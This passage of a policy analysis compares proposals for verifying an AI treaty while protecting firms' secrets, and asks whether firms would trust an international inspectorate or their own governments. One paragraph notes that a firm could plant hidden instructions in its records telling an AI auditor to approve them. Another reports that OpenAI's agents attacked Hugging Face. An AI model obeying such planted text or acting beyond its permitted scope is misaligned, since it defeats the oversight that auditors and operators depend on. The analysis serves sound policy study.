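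Harack thinks companies could apply this approach at scale today. Baker and colleagues have much less confidence in the chips. They point out that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke the protection of an Intel security module with a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and its competitor AMD's related technologies in 2024. Owners often cannot repair a flaw in the hardware, and replacing four million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

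The disagreement is partly about who might try to steal the secrets. Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough to protect commercial models, but would not rely on it to keep state secrets from the United States or China. This distinction doesn't help the leading AI companies much, because their best models are commercial products that foreign intelligence services also want.

### How the three proposals compare

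| | Baker and colleagues | Harack and colleagues | Cankaya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the secret data go | Protected chips, or small clusters that both sides secure, on or off the firm's site | A neutral data centre | An isolated room at the firm's data centre |
| What the verifier receives | Test results, possibly with a limited amount of detail | Commitments and test results | Hashes and a minimal verdict |
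| Main assumptions | Both sides can vet the monitoring devices; large conspiracies tend to leak | States accept inspection and constant monitoring of the hardware | Guards and sensors close off hidden channels; the clusters can reproduce nearly all outgoing traffic |
| What exists | Confidential computing, with known weaknesses; a few experiments on detecting faked training records | Confidential computing; ordinary network and cryptographic technology | Network taps for other purposes; exact replay of a small model |
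| What is missing | Secure monitoring devices and reliable ways to detect fakes | The neutral data centre and the network hardware | A working version of the whole system |
| Time | No overall estimate; measures that rely on people could start soonest | A few years of serious effort; perhaps several months for devices outside the chips | Weeks or months, as a requirement |
| Cost | No overall estimate | Unknown for the network hardware | Below 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, ideally below 1%, as a requirement |

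The time estimates are hard to compare because Harack and colleagues make a forecast that depends on political will, while Cankaya states what a treaty would need. The costs are also hard to compare. At $30,000 a chip, the 200,000 chips in Cankaya's example would cost $6 billion, so the verification equipment would have to cost less than $600 million and preferably less than $60 million. Nobody has yet built a complete system to show whether that is possible.

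The proposals also differ on which cables to tap. Baker and colleagues find that the strongest version would record what individual chips send each other, which would require manufacturers to redesign some of the hardware around the chips. Cankaya mostly avoids this redesign by monitoring only the connections to the outside, which carry readable text such as customers' questions. This approach is cheaper and keeps the tap away from traffic that may contain pieces of the model. It works less well for training, which can involve a whole data centre and send very little outside until it ends.

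Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They want several layers so that a treaty could survive the failure of one. But the layers that are ready now depend on people who know the firm's secrets.

One proposal would limit what a whistleblower reveals. An employee could visit an office guarded by the verifier and read the firm's declarations on a computer, with the screen hidden from both sides' representatives. The employee would report only whether the declarations were true. The verifier would take away a hash to confirm that the firm had shown its employee the same declarations it made elsewhere. This protects the firm's files well, although the employee could still choose to say more.

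These designs protect the firm more against a foreign government than against its own. Cankaya treats a firm and its government as a single party and does not consider whether the government's computer in the isolated room might copy the weights.

### A treaty that takes the model to the agency

*Article XIII* of a draft treaty against dangerous AI gives the inspectorate a much larger role. A new international agency could require tests of any model a firm had trained within the treaty's limits, and use the results to decide whether to change those limits. The agency's officials would carry out the tests at its own facilities or at monitored sites. Member states could learn which tests took place and receive a summary, but could not access a model without its owner's permission.

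The agency must take steps to protect sensitive information, and a note to the article quotes the secrecy duty in the IAEA's Statute. But the agency may give detailed information to member states or the public if its Director-General thinks this "may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction from advanced AI".

There is a good argument for this power. Suppose the testers discover that a simple trick makes an apparently safe model help an amateur produce a dangerous virus. A sealed computer that reports only "fail" would stop that model, but other developers would need to know the trick to look for the same weakness in their own models, and might need it within days. Under the OPCW's rules, the agency would normally need the consent of the firm's government before sharing the trick, and that government might refuse in order to protect a national champion.

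The firm objects that it cannot predict what the agency will disclose. "May be necessary" is a low standard, and the Director-General alone decides whether it is met. The article does not require the Director-General to consult the firm, obtain a second opinion or choose the least harmful form of disclosure. If the method that made a model dangerous also made it more capable, a detailed warning could spread the danger by leading others to copy the method. A firm that expected the agency to disclose its methods in an emergency would also have a reason to share as little as possible beforehand, which would make the emergency harder to detect.

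A narrower power to disclose could keep most of the benefit. The Director-General could be required to get the agreement of a small standing panel, which could meet within hours. The agency would tell the firm first, then disclose the danger and how to test for it. It would disclose the weights or the training method only if nothing else would work. The firm would still face some risk, because no rule can guarantee secrecy and also allow a useful warning about a secret.

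Even when there is no emergency, human testers also have an advantage over sealed machines because they can try something else when they notice something odd, while automatic tests have to be written in advance. Baker and colleagues describe a range of options, from a single yes or no to auditors who see everything. One option in between is to use AI auditors, which can design new tests as they go. The operators can wipe the AI auditors' memory afterwards. Their reliability is uncertain, however. For example, a firm could hide text in its records that instructs the AI auditor to approve them.

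Where a model is tested matters more than the draft suggests. A model tested at a monitored site could stay on its owner's computers, but testing at the agency's own facilities would probably require the agency to hold a copy. After a few years, the agency could have the models of every leading developer in one place. The thefts from regulators and international bodies described earlier happened when skilled intruders were scarce. In 2026, AI models became much better at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems, so attackers can now try more routes with fewer experts, and a central store would hold far more worth stealing than any one firm. An agency that tested models' hacking skills would also be running models capable of hacking inside its own buildings.

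This problem is milder for the neutral data centre, which could delete each firm's data after a check. Keeping everything at the firms spreads the risk but does not remove it. A weakness shared by several sites could expose them all, and a small developer may protect its weights less well than a specialised agency would.

### What inspectors remember

Harack notes that people can recall what they have seen, whereas programmers can write code that keeps only what the task requires, and both sides can check that code. The technical designs still need people to inspect the cables, guard the isolated room and investigate when a record does not match. These people would see less than a chemical inspector who walks through a plant, but a data centre's layout can be valuable, and they might see much more during an investigation. Cankaya suggests inspection teams of people from different backgrounds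 who watch one another. This makes it harder to steal a document but does not stop inspectors from remembering what they saw.

AI companies could hire inspectors away for several times their salary. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that arms control has usually recruited from fields with few private-sector alternatives, and that the OPCW already loses experienced staff because of its seven-year limit on service. An AI inspectorate with the same limit would regularly send people who had seen several companies' methods back to an industry that wanted to hire them.

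A five-year secrecy agreement like the OPCW's would outlast most commercial secrets in AI, but breaches would be difficult to prove. A former inspector who remembers that a certain mixture of training data worked badly can steer a new employer away from it without copying a file or mentioning the old employer, and may not realize they are doing so.

It is much easier to find out where a former inspector works. A rule against joining an AI developer for two years would probably cover at least one generation of models, but few good engineers would accept it without compensation. If an inspectorate had 100 inspectors, about as many as the OPCW has, and each served seven years, some 14 would leave annually. Paying each of them $500,000 a year for two years would cost about $14 million annually, or around 15% of the OPCW's budget. That is a lot for an international organisation but very little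 for the AI industry, which could pay it through a levy.

California, where several leading AI developers are based, does not enforce most contracts that stop people from joining a competitor. Instead of relying on such contracts, a treaty could require governments to forbid their AI companies from hiring recent inspectors, since companies are easier to find and fine than individuals. This would not stop an inspector from selling secrets to a foreign intelligence service, which could buy them without a company hiring the inspector.

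## Whether AI firms would trust an international body or their own government

Even designs that keep model weights in a firm's own building require an outsider to see some records. A treaty could have firms send these records directly to an international body or through their own government. No published survey or interview study appears to have asked AI companies which they would prefer. The best evidence is how other industries reacted when international inspectors wanted to visit them, and what AI companies already disclose to outsiders.

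### Chemicals, medicines and centrifuges

The American chemical industry had more than a decade to influence the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members made most of the country's basic industrial chemicals, advised American negotiators, met foreign delegations in Geneva and helped arrange trial inspections. Will Carpenter, a Monsanto executive, led much of this work. The treaty contains many of the protections companies wanted, such as limits on what inspectors may ask for and written agreements for individual plants.

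When the Senate debated the treaty in 1997, the association lobbied for ratification. The treaty was about to take effect with or without the United States, and three years later member countries would have to stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside it. The association estimated that this could cost American companies up to $600 million a year in exports. Their plants in Germany or Belgium would face inspections even if the United States stayed out. The companies therefore had good reason to accept international inspectors, even if they trusted them no more than their own government, which submits the companies' declarations and escorts the inspectors.

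American drug makers opposed similar inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, a 1972 treaty with no inspectorate. From 1995 to 2001, the treaty's members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, visits and an organisation to implement them. The drug makers' association, PhRMA, could accept investigations of suspected violations, but not routine visits.

Some of the drug makers' secrets were easier to copy. Certain medicines come from a strain of bacteria or yeast that a company has spent years improving, and a rival could grow the strain from a few cells on a cotton swab. Whoever has the strain, like whoever has a model's weights, has much of what they need to make the product. Drug companies also had research they had not yet patented, and disclosing it early can make a patent impossible.

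Weak secrecy rules were probably not the main problem. *Article IV* (Pearson and Sims, 2000) reprints the protocol's draft rules, some of which were stricter than the OPCW's. Staff secrecy agreements, unlike the OPCW's, would have had no end date. A government could have stopped any member of staff from seeing confidential information about its territory by objecting within 30 days. If 60 days of consultations about a leak failed, a state could have taken the case to a Confidentiality Commission. Negotiators were also considering, but had not agreed, whether the organisation's own immunity could be waived. However, visitors would still have remembered what they saw in the plant, and only governments could have brought a case.

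In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not support the draft protocol. He argued that it would do little to catch cheats and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) mentions only the concern about proprietary information. But the US government also wanted to protect its research on defences against biological weapons, so it might have rejected the protocol even if the drug makers had supported it.

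The same companies routinely admit inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), who read production records and take samples. They may do so for commercial reasons rather than because they trust their own government more than an international body. A company that shuts out the FDA cannot sell its medicines in the United States, but it lost no sales when the protocol failed. Some American drug makers also admitted British inspectors in order to sell in Britain, so they did not reject inspectors simply for being foreign.

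In 2004 Brazil hid the centrifuges at its state-owned uranium enrichment plant in Resende from IAEA inspectors behind panels. Its navy had developed the centrifuges, and Brazil said it had to protect their unusually efficient design. Some outside experts suspected that the panels concealed foreign technology. By the end of the year, the two sides had agreed that inspectors could see the pipes and valves around the centrifuges, while the machines stayed largely hidden. The IAEA could accept this because it mainly needed to know where the uranium went.

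| | Secret at risk | Part in drafting the rules | Market at stake | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American chemical makers | Process conditions and customer lists; a rival would still have to build a plant | Advised negotiators for over a decade | Up to $600 million a year in exports, by their own estimate | Backed ratification |
| American drug makers | Production strains and unpatented research | Advised Washington, mainly on what to refuse | Very little | Opposed routine visits; Washington rejected the protocol |
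| Brazil | A centrifuge design, useful to competitors and to bomb makers | Negotiated its own safeguards agreement as a state | Very little; the fuel was for its own reactors | Hid the machines, then compromised |

Market access was probably the most important difference. Drug makers had equally valuable secrets when the FDA or the British inspectors came, but they let them in because they wanted to sell their drugs. Three cases are too few to establish which difference mattered most, especially as the chemical makers had less to lose, more influence and more to gain than the drug makers.

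AI companies' secrets are more like a drug maker's than a chemical company's, and no treaty yet offers them a market in return for accepting inspections. They also lack the bargaining position Brazil had at Resende, where the state owned the secret and so could hold up an agreement for months. A private developer that wanted to put panels around its equipment would first have to convince its government that this was worth a diplomatic dispute.

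### What AI companies already disclose

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give the US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) access to major new models before and after their release. Both companies also work with Britain's AI Security Institute. In September 2025 they said they had given government testers versions of models without some safeguards, along with unpublished details of how the safeguards worked. The testers can usually work while the weights stay on the company's computers.

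These arrangements are voluntary. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) reports that the wider scheme for government scrutiny of new models, which President Trump ordered in June 2026, is also voluntary. Companies also get expert help in return. American nuclear-weapons experts, for example, helped Anthropic build a filter that recognises dangerous questions about nuclear weapons. The US government would not share the knowledge behind such a filter with an international body that had Russian and Chinese staff.

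American AI companies already send some confidential information directly to the European Union, a foreign body with 27 member states. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed its code of practice, under which developers send the European Commission reports on the risks of their most capable models. Meta refused to sign, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to demand documents, request access to a model or its source code, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The companies accept this supervision because they want to sell in Europe, much as the drug makers accepted British inspectors.

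In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had started getting access much like an employee's. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it, "like compute or training information", was commercially sensitive. A treaty inspectorate would probably ask for the same kinds of information.

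NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes the terms of METR's access to Anthropic. Six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but they may not see customer data, legally privileged papers or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing what the company removed. Newer partners have less favorable terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews Anthropic's work on chemical and biological risks, still needs the company's approval to publish.

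Both companies feared that even evaluators they had chosen themselves might take proprietary information to rivals, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The negotiators discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring an evaluator from working inside two companies at once. An inspectorate could accept the first condition, since government escorts already accompany chemical inspectors. It would find the second much harder to accept, because its inspectors have to visit competing companies.

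OpenAI signed its own agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's promise of access to saved versions of models, source code and training data, depending on what each assessment needs. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

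Apollo's six-person team may not publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a point, Apollo may report that it declined. Baker and colleagues expect treaty inspectors' interviews to raise a similar problem, because they could reveal sensitive information. They suggest limiting the interviews to a narrow set of agreed questions.

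These agreements show that AI companies will open very sensitive material to outsiders under some conditions. But the companies choose the evaluators, write much of the contract and can decline to renew it. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated OpenAI's agents after they attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. The two nonprofits stood by their conclusions, but acknowledged that the risk of deterring companies from inviting evaluators had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report. An inspectorate with a legal right of entry would not need an invitation. Companies may therefore be willing to admit METR as much because they keep control as because they trust it with their secrets.

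The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September leaves companies with similar control. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to partner with an outside auditor or evaluator, and to have independent board members oversee the auditors' reports. According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, the document has no legal force, puts no federal agency in charge and does not name the auditors. A company could fulfil the accord without giving the government any new records.

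Company leaders have also spoken in favour of international oversight. In May 2023 Altman and two colleagues wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, with the power to inspect systems and require audits. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested a similar body in 2025. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for global cooperation in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Such statements are easy to make while no inspectorate exists. Altman and his colleagues also left open whether companies would report to the body directly or through governments.

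### What a government can offer

A firm's own government can protect its secrets by vetting the officials who handle the data, having them work in secure buildings and prosecuting any who leak. It can also pursue thieves outside government. Federal prosecutors prosecuted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, for stealing files about the company's AI chips and software while he was working with Chinese start-ups. An international inspectorate has no police or prosecutors, and might not be able to tell a firm much about a suspect who had returned to their own country.

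The government often has its own reasons to keep the secret. The United States restricts exports of AI chips to China, and would undermine that policy if it let a description of an American training method reach a Chinese laboratory. This shared interest is strongest for model weights and ways around a model's safeguards. It is weaker for price lists and release dates, which matter to the firm's competitors but hardly affect national security.

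Another advantage is that a firm can challenge a domestic agency's demand for documents in court, which it could seldom do against an organisation with immunity.

### When the government is the opponent

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense shows how a government can pressure a domestic company. Anthropic did not allow the military to use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the department wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed using the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide its technology. Days later, he designated the company a supply-chain risk instead.

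Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* describes the designation as a label historically reserved for foreign adversaries. President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth also barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even if it was unrelated to defence. The government later conceded that Hegseth's ban had no basis in statute, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic v. DoW*.

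Anthropic went to court twice, with different results. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in California permanently blocked one designation, finding that the government had punished the company for its criticism and had given it no chance to respond first. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold another designation, which rested on a broader procurement law. The department had skipped procedures that this law requires, but the majority called the error harmless, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (13 November 2026) describes the challenge as unresolved.

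The dispute was about how the military could use a model, and nobody accused the department of leaking Anthropic's secrets. But the appeals court used facts about the technology against the company. The majority thought Claude's training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic could not alter the model after delivery, and cited occasions when Claude had refused the government's requests. If a treaty required firms to tell their governments how they train their models, an official could use those declarations to justify a similar decision.

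Both sides can cite this case. A company whose government had threatened to take its technology might not want to send that government regular reports. But Anthropic could sue, and it won at least one of its two cases. If an international organisation had made a damaging decision about the company, an American court probably could not have reviewed it.

Other parts of the government also want information. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) expects the Federal Trade Commission to compel executives to testify and produce documents in its investigation of several leading AI companies. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that reviews could also be used in private lawsuits. If a review shows that a company knew about a possible harm and did not respond properly, someone whom the model later harmed could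 cite it as evidence of negligence.

A government may also favour a firm's competitor or give a job to its owner. In February 2025, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, which Elon Musk then led, gained access to systems at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The bureau held confidential information about payment companies, and Musk's company X had just announced a payment service. No public evidence shows that anyone passed on a rival's data. But Musk owned xAI too, and another AI developer would have reason to ask who in the US government could see its confidential information.

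### What an international body could not do to a firm

An inspectorate could embarrass a firm by reporting a violation, but unlike a government, it could not cancel the firm's contracts, tax it, break it up or put its managers on trial. The files of international organisations are usually inviolable, so someone suing an AI company could not get a court to seize the inspectorate's copy of a damaging test result, but could still ask the court to order the company to produce its own.

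The main objection to an international inspectorate is that some of its staff would be citizens of rival states. A government can refuse an inspector it distrusts, and a treaty could let it refuse office staff as well, as the biological weapons protocol would have done. These vetoes would keep an obvious intelligence officer away from firms' files, but they would not help much against a capable, honest engineer whose government later put pressure on their family.

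Member states may be a bigger worry than the inspectorate's staff, particularly if they could request every declaration, as they can at the OPCW. Baker and colleagues point out that national intelligence services already spy on foreign AI programmes, and that giving an international agency the same power would expose states to new risks. An AI company could reasonably insist that the inspectorate examine only what firms declare and do no spying of its own.

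Sending data directly to the inspectorate would also give a firm only limited protection from its own government, which could ask for the same records under domestic law and might already have them. The main change would be that the government no longer received the records automatically. Officials would have to make a specific demand, which the firm could anticipate and perhaps contest. That chance to object may be worth having for a firm that fears a hostile administration, but a firm that trusts its government would gain almost nothing and would have one more organisation to worry about.

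### An American, a Chinese and a European firm

An American developer would probably trust its own government over an international body with model weights and dangerous test results. Any useful AI treaty would need China as a member, and few American executives would want Chinese officials to have a better chance of obtaining either. The choice is closer for compute records, because a foreign rival would learn something about the firm's plans from them, but American regulators could also use them to build a case against the firm. Anthropic has more reason to worry about this than a company on good terms with the White House, but an election can change which companies those are. CCIA, a technology trade association, calls the September ruling troubling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), so the concern extends beyond one company.

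Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, might rank the risks differently, because records of where its chips run would interest American export-control officials at least as much as they would interest a foreign competitor.

A Chinese developer would have little choice. China's Data Security Law bars companies from giving data stored in the country to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without official approval, and Beijing would surely want similar control over data for a treaty. Developers already submit their public chatbots to the Cyberspace Administration of China before launch, so the government knows a good deal about them. Several leading companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, also publish the weights of many of their models, which leaves less to steal. Their compute records could be more sensitive, because they might show American officials which restricted chips a company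 had obtained and from whom.

Chinese companies may fear their own government as well. Regulators fined Alibaba the equivalent of $2.8 billion in 2021 for abusing its market power. But a Chinese company could not easily fight the state in court, as Anthropic did, or say that it would rather trust foreigners. If Chinese developers all endorsed going through their government, that would be weak evidence of what they actually preferred.

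The inspectorate's location could matter to both Chinese and American firms. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and suggested Shanghai for its headquarters. Chinese companies would probably find an inspectorate there easier to accept, while American companies would expect Chinese intelligence to read any information it held.

A European developer such as France's Mistral is subject to both its own government and the European Union. Its largest competitors are American and Chinese, so it would have reason to distrust an inspectorate that those two countries dominated. It might prefer to report to a European body that dealt with the inspectorate on its behalf. Euratom already does this for nuclear plants by collecting operators' uranium accounts and sending reports to the IAEA. A company could then sue in the EU courts in Luxembourg if the European body leaked its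 secrets, and France alone would not control the company's information.

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, argues that the American dispute could not have happened in the same way in Europe. European companies may therefore have less to fear from dealing with their own governments. However, each member state remains responsible for its own national security, so the EU might not be able to protect a developer in a dispute with its own defence ministry.

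### Data centres in other countries

For a company that operates abroad, "its own government" could mean the government of its home country or that of the country where a site is located. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the country where a plant is located declares it, even if the owner is foreign. OpenAI has announced that it will use a large data centre in Abu Dhabi built by the Emirati company G42. If an AI treaty copied the Convention, the government of the United Arab Emirates would declare that site and escort the inspectors. OpenAI would then have to trust officials who are not accountable to American voters or courts.

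The state route also creates more copies of a firm's records. If a developer has data centres in five countries, five governments each receive some of its records and pass them to the inspectorate, so six organisations hold them. Under the direct route, only the inspectorate receives them, apart from whatever the escorts see. A firm that would choose the state route at home might therefore prefer the direct route for its foreign sites.

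Storing an international inspectorate's records abroad would not necessarily put them beyond the reach of American authorities. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets those authorities order American cloud and communications providers to produce data under their control, wherever it is stored. A treaty could instead let each firm's home government report on all the firm's data centres, which would suit many American companies. Host countries might refuse, because a foreign government would be reporting on data centres on their territory and the American government would know more about those sites than they did.
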